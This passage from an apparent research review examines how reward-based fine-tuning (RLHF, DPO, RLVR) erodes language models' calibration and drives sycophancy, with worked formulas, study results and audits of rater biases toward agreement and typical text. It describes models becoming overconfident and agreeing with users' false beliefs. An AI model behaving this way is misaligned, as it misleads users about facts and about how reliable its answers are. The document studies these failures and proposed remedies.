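The reward is highest when the model always says A, but log loss is then infinite because the model gives 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Always choosing A is sensible for answering the questions, as it would be for a student taking the same exam, but the model's probabilities no longer reflect how likely A is to be right. The grading in this example contains no errors, so by the flawless-feedback test the loss of calibration is objective-caused.

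A KL penalty reduces this effect. If the reference model starts at 60/30/10, the formula for the optimum gives about 68/25/7 at β = 1 and 97.5/2.4/0.1 at β = 0.1. The model is somewhat overconfident even at β = 1, where the penalty is stronger.

For a single stated number, the usual proper rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the model answers A and states a confidence of q. Its average Brier score is

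$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2 = (q-0.6)^2 + 0.24$$

Lower scores are better, so the best statement is 60%, which scores 0.24. Claiming 90% scores 0.33 and claiming 100% scores 0.40. If the penalty were the plain gap between confidence and outcome instead of its square, the average would be 0.6 − 0.2q, and the best policy would be to claim 100%.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model can bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy on the dataset as its confidence in every answer. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

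### Why next-word training calibrates whole answers

Log loss explains why a pretrained model's probabilities for the next word tend to be calibrated. It is less obvious why the same training should make agreement among whole answers a calibrated measure of confidence, since "Paris," "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a meaning but use different words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right.

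Suppose a model is 70% confident by this measure on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Whenever the largest group holds 70% of the probability, we could scale down the probability of every answer in it until the group holds 60%. This edit would lower the average log loss on those questions by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no edit of this kind lowers its loss.

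The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn, so few of them should remain afterward. It also requires this edit to be easy to learn. A model that writes word by word would have to start shifting probability at the first word, which it can do only if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker versions of both steps and leave the full versions as conjectures.

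The last condition concerns the model's own answers, right or wrong, so researchers can test it without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models (models with only pretraining) of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter saw only a grade-school math problem and had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers. Models whose adapters predicted this well also tended to be well calibrated.

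### What happens when a reward replaces log loss

The proof depends on log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that such training can break calibration, but note that their theory doesn't rule out a model staying calibrated.

The study included more than 650 tests on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of math problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with less than a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral-7B allowed a closer comparison. The base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

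The DPO version was also trained on preference pairs that the other two weren't, so the data could be responsible. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) kept the training data the same and varied the objective, training Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. They measured confidence using the option probabilities or, for open-ended questions, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. The ECE was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.135 after GRPO and 0.117 after DPO. Accuracy was between 80 and 82% in all three cases, so it can't explain a difference this large.

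This is good evidence that the objective matters, but it doesn't show a calibrated model losing its calibration. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.163, which GRPO and DPO slightly reduced. Xie and colleagues attribute that reduction to higher accuracy. Training with log loss corrected the starting model's miscalibration, while reward training on the same data mostly did not.

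The pattern of the remaining error fits the worked example. Confidence stayed near zero where accuracy was low, then jumped to nearly one past some threshold. After GRPO and DPO, the jump on trivia questions came at about 50% accuracy, where a model rewarded for judging its own answers correctly should switch from always saying "No" to always saying "Yes."

To show the practical effect, Xie and colleagues also built a system that looks up a trivia question whenever the model's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. With the fine-tuned model, the share rose from about 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

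Reasoning step by step before answering can also break calibration, even without reward training. In the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models that reasoned this way on math problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. This fits the theory, since a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its answer from the question alone. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. An evaluation of a reasoning model can therefore mix the effects of reward training with those of step-by-step reasoning.

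### Collapse onto one solution

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, apply the argument about reward to whole solutions under RLVR. They state that, without a term that favors variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. The detailed proof in their appendix supports only the weaker claim that the reward permits this collapse without requiring it, as with any tied answers. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe could still push training toward collapse.

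A model that collapses onto a correct solution is certain and right, so it isn't overconfident on that question. It can be overconfident on new questions, however. Ma and colleagues argue that a model that is nearly certain on a training question will be nearly certain on similar ones, even though a small change in a question can make the same solution wrong. This is plausible, but the proof about the optimum doesn't establish it, because it is a claim about how training generalizes.

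They also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and no KL penalty, measuring confidence as the probability of the entire written solution. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49 to 60% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, this measure can't exceed ECE, so the reported values are probably averages over the overconfident answers alone. The model made fewer errors, but where it was overconfident, the gap between its confidence and accuracy grew.

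Ma and colleagues present this as a conflict built into the objective. They prove that if a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, the update that most improves accuracy works against the one that improves calibration. But they derive the calibration update with accuracy held fixed. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, which probably explains the lower ECE.

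### GPT-4 and a study that found little harm

The best-known measurement is from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the ECE of GPT-4's option probabilities rose about tenfold, from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after RLHF. OpenAI also reported that the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of other exams, so a loss of knowledge is an unlikely cause. Newer figures are hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

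Some of this damage may be easy to undo. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that RLHF models looked very miscalibrated, but that a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. This setting raises each probability to the power of 1/2.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1, which turns a 97/3 split into about 80/20. If that works, training has exaggerated the model's confidence but preserved most of the information in its probabilities.

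The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature can't repair, and the formula for the optimum gives a reason to expect this. In the 60/30/10 example with β = 0.1, restoring the odds of A to B takes a temperature of about 5.3, while restoring the odds of B to C takes about 2.8, so no single temperature restores both. No temperature can bring back an option whose probability has fallen to zero.

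Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, seem to contradict the GPT-4 result. They measured LLaMA-7B's calibration after each stage of training and found that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, harmed it. Three epochs of RLHF then did no significant further harm.

Several differences between the two studies could reconcile their results. OpenAI compared a pretrained model with a finished one, so some of GPT-4's loss of calibration may have come from supervised fine-tuning before RLHF. Zhu and colleagues began RLHF with a model that had already lost much of its calibration, so it had less to lose. They also used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA limited the damage in their instruction-tuning experiments and may have done the same during RLHF. They trained their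 reward model on GPT-4's rankings of whole responses but measured calibration only on the probability of one word or option letter, and such a reward need not push those probabilities toward 0 or 1. The study doesn't separate these possibilities, so it shows that one fairly gentle round of RLHF was harmless, but not that reward training generally is.

Its finding about instruction tuning is harder for the theory to explain, because instruction tuning minimizes log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Zhu and colleagues made three passes through machine-written instructions, many of them similar to one another, and calibration generally got worse with more training. More varied instructions from human volunteers did less harm. Log loss rewards calibration on data like the training data, so it does not guarantee calibration when those data are narrow or differ from the questions users later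 ask. A model can also memorize a small dataset instead of learning the true probabilities.

### What the theory leaves open

The worked example covers option probabilities directly. It extends to agreement among repeated answers, because if a model always answers A, its repeated answers all match. Stated confidence is different, because a program that checks only the final answer gives "A, and I'm 60% sure" the same reward as "A, and I'm 99% sure."

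*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) classifies a correctness-only reward as biased toward neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out the drawback that nothing in the objective discourages confident errors. When a confident and a hedged version of an answer earn equal reward, training with a KL penalty keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, so in theory the model's way of expressing confidence comes from earlier training.

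The results from Ma and colleagues roughly fit this. They also asked their model to state its confidence, and after GRPO its overconfidence by this measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, while accuracy rose by 11 points. But the stated confidence became less informative, as the probability that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 61% to 53%, barely above chance.

Refusing to answer is a partial exception. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the observation that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A reward that works this way discourages a model from admitting ignorance. In the worked example, even guessing option C, which is right only one time in ten, scores higher on average than abstaining.

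If preference training makes a model state higher confidence without being right more often, the cause is probably what the reward favors. Reward models that score confident-sounding answers higher would have this effect, which would make it a side effect of flawed feedback. A reward can also favor accurate statements of confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness, so that a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Always giving the one highest-reward statement does no harm in that case, since a model that always says "60% sure" on questions it has a 60% chance of getting right is perfectly calibrated.

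## Theory: when maximizing reward makes a model agree with its user

Maximizing reward tends to make a model's answers less varied whatever the reward favors, but it can make the model agree with false claims either more or less often. Shapira and colleagues (ICML 2026) derive this effect on sycophancy from the same formula for the optimum π\*. On a given prompt, the direction of the effect depends on which answers the reward favors, and its size depends heavily on how strong the optimization is.

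### How agreement changes at the optimum

The analysis covers prompts in which the user states a false belief. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. Shapira and colleagues label each possible answer A = 1 if it endorses the user's belief and A = 0 if it corrects the belief. The average of A over a model's answers to a prompt is the probability that the model agrees with the user. The average of this probability over all such prompts is the model's overall level of sycophancy.

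Their first theorem compares the probability of agreement before and after training. (The formulas below replace their β with the one used here.) In the formula for π\*, Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), so the trained model's average of A is the reference model's average of A · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the reference model's average of A leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

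The covariance is positive if, among the answers the reference model writes, the agreeing ones have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the others. Z is always positive, so it doesn't affect the sign. The proof works for any bounded property of an answer. For example, A could measure how warmly an answer praises the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem also covers flattery that involves no factual claim.

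When A is only 0 or 1, the result is easier to read as odds. Let p be the reference model's probability of agreeing and p\* the trained model's. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{M_1}{M_0}$$

Under weak optimization β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so only the average rewards matter. The change in the probability of agreement is then approximately

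$$p(1-p)\,\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

where Δ is the reward gap. Everything else in this expression is positive, so agreement rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative. The factor p(1−p) means that training has the most effect where the reference model wavers. The same gap moves a prompt with 50% agreement about 13 times as far as one with 2%.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.25. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all correcting answers earn the same reward, so that M₁/M₀ is exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, a reward gap of +0.2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. This raises them to 1.85, so the model agrees 65% of the time. A gap of −0.2 divides the original odds by the same factor, and agreement falls to about 3%.

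| β | Gap of +0.2 | Gap of 0 | Gap of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 20% | 0.5% |

A gap of 0.2 is small. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it means that raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons.

The weak-optimization formula works well at β = 1, where it predicts a change of 3.2 percentage points in either direction. At β = 0.1 it predicts a change of 32 points, but a fall from 20% can't exceed 20 points. The formula indicates the direction of the change, but not its size under strong optimization.

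Whether the gap is positive or negative, a small enough β produces the concentration that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes, but sycophancy rises only if the gap favors agreement. With flawless feedback, M₀ would exceed M₁ at every β. In this theory, then, flawed feedback causes sycophancy, even though the objective can turn a 55% preference among raters into 93% agreement.

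Whether agreement rises or falls on average across prompts can also depend on β. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time on every prompt, and the reward gap is +0.2 on 35% of prompts and −0.2 on the other 65%. At β = 1, overall agreement falls slightly, to 19%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 25%, and as β shrinks further it approaches 35%. This happens because agreement can fall by at most 20 points where the reward favors correction but can rise by up to 80 points where it favors agreement. A reward model that favors correction on most prompts, and favors agreement by the same margin on the rest, can therefore still make the model more sycophantic overall. This doesn't make sycophancy objective-caused, because flawless feedback would leave no prompts on which the reward favors agreement.

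### When rare answers decide the outcome

The reward gap compares averages, but strong optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, even if they are rare. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case in which every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while most corrections earn 0 and a few earn much more. Suppose 1% of corrections earn 2. The average correction earns 0.02, so the reward gap is +0.98. If the model agrees 20% of the time before optimization, agreement rises to 55% at β = 0.5. But it falls to 14% at β = 0.2 and to 0.1% at β = 0.1, because a lower β means stronger optimization, which favors the few corrections that earn 2.

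The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 99% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the most charming 1% earn 2. Corrections now earn far more on average than agreeing answers, and at β = 0.5 agreement falls from 20% to 5%. But at β = 0.1 it rises to 98%. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or tested only a lightly optimized model, would think that training was reducing agreement.

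*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about errors in a learned reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models the paper tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this failure may not affect them. But the two examples above don't depend on heavy tails, since no reward in them exceeds 2.

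### Tests on public reward models

To test whether real rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took their prompts from a collection that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) built for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. These prompts add a user's opinion to questions from standard factual benchmarks. In some conversations, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

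For each prompt, the team generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's stance, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put factual accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons.

The average reward was higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so larger models didn't seem to do better. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

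These figures are a rough estimate of how often the reward models prefer agreement to truth. Shapira and colleagues point out that their instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more assertive, and the team did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the theory badly. In one published sample, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, so there is no false claim for the model to correct.

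The team next tested whether the gaps predict behavior under best-of-N selection. This method uses only the ranking of the answers, so a reward of 2 beats a reward of 1 no more decisively than 1.1 would. If U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the change in the probability of agreement is

$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

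We can check this by counting for N = 2. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and an agreeing answer outscores a correcting one in 60% of pairings. Both answers agree in 4% of draws, and in another 32% one agrees and one corrects. The agreeing answer wins 60% of those mixed draws, so the selected answer agrees 23.2% of the time. The change in agreement depends on how often agreeing answers win, and the kind of answer that wins more often usually, but not always, has the higher average score.

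Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts into a positive-gap group and a negative-gap group. A different model, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3, then wrote the candidate answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often in the positive-gap group and less often in the negative-gap group.

Some of this match was expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. But gaps measured on one model's instructed answers also correctly predicted the direction of change for another model's ordinary answers. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored correction, which is direct evidence that selecting for reward doesn't always increase sycophancy.

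Their comparison with a model trained by reinforcement learning is weaker evidence. They found that a version of the same Llama model trained with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. Judging by its name and starting point, this version comes from *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Yin and colleagues trained their models against their own reward model, which scores short segments of text, with a KL coefficient of 0.01. If the model is theirs, none of the three reward models that Shapira and colleagues measured was used to train it, so the comparison can't confirm a prediction based on those reward models' gaps. It does fit the calculation above, in which overall sycophancy rises although the reward favors correction on most prompts.

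An earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows that the same reward model can have opposite effects depending on how it is used. They tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to defer to a user's opinion on factual questions. They also showed less mimicry, in which a user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and the model repeats the mistake. But mimicry increased while Claude 2 was being trained with reinforcement learning against that reward model.

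The covariance theorem allows for this, because the covariance depends on the starting model's answers, and the two experiments started from different models. But reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N selection, changes one set of weights using many kinds of prompts, so what the model learns on some prompts can carry over to others. The theorem does not account for this.

### What the theory leaves out

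The formulas assume that training can find the best distribution of answers for each prompt without affecting the others. Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They acknowledge that real training meets none of these assumptions and that this could change the predicted effects.

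Carry-over between prompts matters most for the question of cause because it could be a third source of sycophancy, explained neither by flawed feedback nor by which behavior maximizes reward. Even a flawless rater would often want a model to go along with the user, for example when someone says they prefer short emails. A model could learn a general habit of deference from such cases and then apply it to false claims, even when the reward favors correcting them.

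The theory also takes as given how often the reference model agrees with its user. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute. They add that if the preference model had strongly penalized sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained.

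The label A also doesn't record why a model agreed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains whether a user's claim changes a model's answer by separating how far the claim moves the model from how certain the model was beforehand. Across 13 models, some only pretrained and some trained further, the later training changed this prior certainty far more than it changed the effect of the claim. A rise in agreement may therefore mean that a model is less certain of its own answers, not that it gives users' opinions more weight. Conversely, if reward training leaves a model nearly certain of its answer, the model may resist a user's claim even though it is no less inclined to defer.

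### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They consider all models that agree with a false claim no more often than the reference model does, and pick the one closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary optimum. They prove that there is exactly one such model, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that endorses the false claim. With β as defined here,

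$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{M_1}{M_0}\right)$$

In the worked example with a gap of +0.2, λ is 0.2, and agreement returns to 20%. If the gap is zero or negative, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change the odds between any two agreeing answers or between any two corrections. The model therefore keeps whatever else it learned from the reward, such as a preference for clear explanations. It also keeps the 20% agreement it started with, because the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing.

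Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. A single λ, chosen so that average agreement over all false-belief prompts doesn't rise, is more practical but protects much less. In the earlier example with a positive gap on 35% of prompts and β = 0.1, a λ of about 0.05 brings the average back to 20%. But the model still agrees 53% of the time on prompts where agreeing earns more reward, and the average is unchanged only because agreement has fallen to 2% on the rest.

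Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty. They asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes telling it that the user really liked or really disliked the poem, and measured how much the feedback shifted toward the user's opinion. When they used an ordinary reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, the shift grew with the number of answers. They then trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from the reward model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward. With this corrected reward, selecting among more answers reduced the shift.

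This is good evidence that a penalty can reverse the effect of optimization, but it doesn't test the minimal penalty, because Papadatos and Freedman set the weight by a rule of thumb, making the penalty vary three-quarters as much as the reward, and because an opinion about a poem isn't a false belief. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty, and they say the more important question is whether it preserves the other benefits of preference training.

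Any such penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. An answer can support a false belief without stating it, by mentioning only the facts that fit, and it's hard to tell a neutral answer from a soft endorsement. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. The developer must also know which of the users' beliefs are false, and for many questions, raters would have needed the same knowledge to give accurate feedback.

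### From the reward gap back to the raters

To find out why a reward might favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. They then average this over all the mixed pairs that the reference model could produce to get their mixed-pair statistic, B.

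The Bradley–Terry formula makes the log-odds for a pair equal to the difference between the two rewards. If the formula describes the raters correctly and the reward model fits them perfectly, averaging over mixed pairs gives B on one side and the reward gap on the other, so the two are equal. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't enter B at all. (Real reward models generalize from limited data and may pick up a preference for agreement from other comparisons. The agreement that Olmo 3 acquired from neutral-looking pairs suggests that this can happen.)

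Balancing the opinions in the prompts won't necessarily remove the bias. B measures whether raters favor the side that the user took, not whether they favor one side of the debate, so a dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users can still have a positive B on every prompt.

Agreement can also win most comparisons while B is negative, so counting wins isn't enough. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections in 60% of comparisons, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but B is about −0.09 because the bad answers lose so heavily. Very weak optimization would therefore reduce sycophancy. But β = 1 is already enough to raise agreement from 20% to 25% if all corrections earn the same reward, because training mostly removes the terrible agreeing answers and makes the popular ones more common.

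Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters prefer one correction to an agreeing answer, that agreeing answer to a second correction, and the second correction to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. In their case B is about +0.32 but the best-fitting reward has a gap of about −0.07, so raters lean toward agreement on average while the reward tends to be higher for correction.

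They prove that this can't happen if B is large enough relative to the reward model's errors. If every preference probability on mixed pairs, both real and fitted, lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are off by ε on average, then the reward gap is at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

This guarantee requires a small average error. For example, with δ = 0.1 and raters who choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, B is 0.2, and the bound guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. With a larger error, the gap may still be positive, but the theorem no longer rules out a negative one.

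The theorems don't explain why raters would favor agreement, and the experiments scored reward models, not raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may find an agreeing answer more supportive or tactful even without sharing the user's belief, which would fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters tend to prefer answers matching the user's views. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and judge the agreeing answer correct.

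If shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater and the user are the same person. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this kind of feedback, which thumbs-up buttons in chat products collect, produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than ratings by independent people. They don't test the conjecture in their paper, but researchers could run a simple test by having each prompt's writer and a stranger rate the same pairs of answers, then training a separate reward model on each set of ratings.

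## Audits of feedback data: what raters and reward models favor

Researchers can look for biases in raters and reward models without training a new model. They can compare the answers raters chose with those they rejected, or change one detail of an answer and see how a reward model's score changes. These audits have found a bias toward agreeing with the user, although it is weaker and less consistent than many accounts of sycophancy assume. They have also found biases toward familiar wording and against hedging. Both push models toward artifacts that maximizing reward can also produce on its own, which makes it harder to blame the objective for them.

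### Raters prefer typical text

Psychologists have found that people like familiar things and tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this typicality bias affects raters' comparisons and plays a central role in mode collapse.

Their main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured each answer's typicality as the average log-probability that a pretrained model gives its tokens (words or parts of words), then used logistic regression to predict from typicality which answer was rated more helpful. The weight on typicality was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, both far from zero. When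 an answer went from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

Some of the weight measured for typicality may reflect sound judgment of quality. The answers in each pair were equally correct, but one may have been clearer or better organized, and such answers may also be easier to predict. Typicality was the only predictor in this regression, so its effect could not be separated from that of quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that text sampled to be improbable is often defective and that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range.

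Zhang and colleagues also checked four preference datasets with five pretrained models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 52% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the pairs were not matched on correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people judged one of the datasets.

### How typicality bias narrows the optimum

To work out what this bias does in training, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the answer's true quality and a bonus for typicality:

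$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The weight α measures how strongly raters favor typical text. (The full version has another term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) The formula for the optimum multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). Putting the biased reward into that exponential produces an extra factor of π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

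$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model tells three equally good bedtime stories 50, 30 and 20% of the time. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and the optimum keeps these shares at every β. If α equals β, γ is 2, so each share is squared. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum of 0.38 gives about 66, 24 and 11%. With γ = 5, the shares are about 92, 7 and 1%. Among equally good answers, typicality bias has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the reference model at a lower temperature of 1/γ.

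The weights from HelpSteer don't belong in this formula as they stand. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the regression used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average corresponds to a weight of only 0.0057 on the total. The difference matters a great deal:

| β | γ if α = 0.57 | γ for 100-token answers | Stories that began at 50/30/20, with the second γ |
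|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.06 | 51/30/19 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 1.6 | 59/27/14 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 6.7 | 97/3/0.2 |

If the HelpSteer weight is typical of other feedback, the bias barely affects long answers under moderate optimization but could make them much less varied under strong optimization. It would affect short answers, such as names or one-line jokes, more.

By the flawless-feedback test, flawed feedback causes this part of mode collapse, since flawless raters would have an α of zero. Zhang and colleagues write that typicality bias may drive collapse even with a perfect reward model, but by "perfect" they mean one that reproduces the raters' judgments, bias included. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not remove the effect, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, because it comes from what raters prefer and not from errors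 in estimating those preferences.

Typicality bias can't explain every case of collapse, since Qwen2.5-3B settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers although no raters were involved. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that later training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge. One might expect both to change if models mainly absorbed their raters' taste. This is only a hint that they don't, because judging an answer and writing one are different tasks.

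### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one each time. Verbalized sampling instead asks for five jokes in one reply, with a probability for each. The idea is that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical one, but if asked for a distribution, it will most likely give a range of jokes.

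They compared this with direct requests and with requests for a plain list, averaging over a range of models. Their diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between answers:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

In creative writing, verbalized sampling reportedly recovered 66.8% of the pretrained model's diversity. Simply asking for a list, without probabilities, accounted for about 60% of the gain on stories, two-thirds on poems and nearly 90% on jokes. Human judges of diversity saw a similar pattern for jokes, but they noticed little improvement in poems and stories until the request included probabilities.

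Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no consistent gain from asking for probabilities. They asked models to list every answer they could think of to open-ended questions, and scored how much of the best possible set of distinct, high-quality answers the models covered. With 200 answers per question, Llama 8B covered 26.1% with the plain request and 23.8% when it also had to give probabilities. GPT-4o's coverage fell from 24.8% to 19.6%. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues originally proposed also did no better than the plain request, with coverage of 25.5% for Llama 8B and 17.5% for GPT-4o.

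The two studies measured different things, and Zhang and colleagues found larger benefits in more capable models, so probabilities may still help in some settings. Liu and colleagues found that answers got worse as a list went on, and that models gave better answers on average when asked for one at a time.

Either way, the remedy is of little use in identifying the cause. It shows that trained models can still produce much of the variety they seem to have lost, but that would be true whether raters or the objective had made one answer dominant. Zhang and colleagues found that the remedy also increased variety in models that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning and in models that had gone through RLVR.

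### Reward models prefer high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that learned rewards depend on the confidence a model states. In theory, a reward that didn't depend on stated confidence would leave it roughly where earlier training put it.

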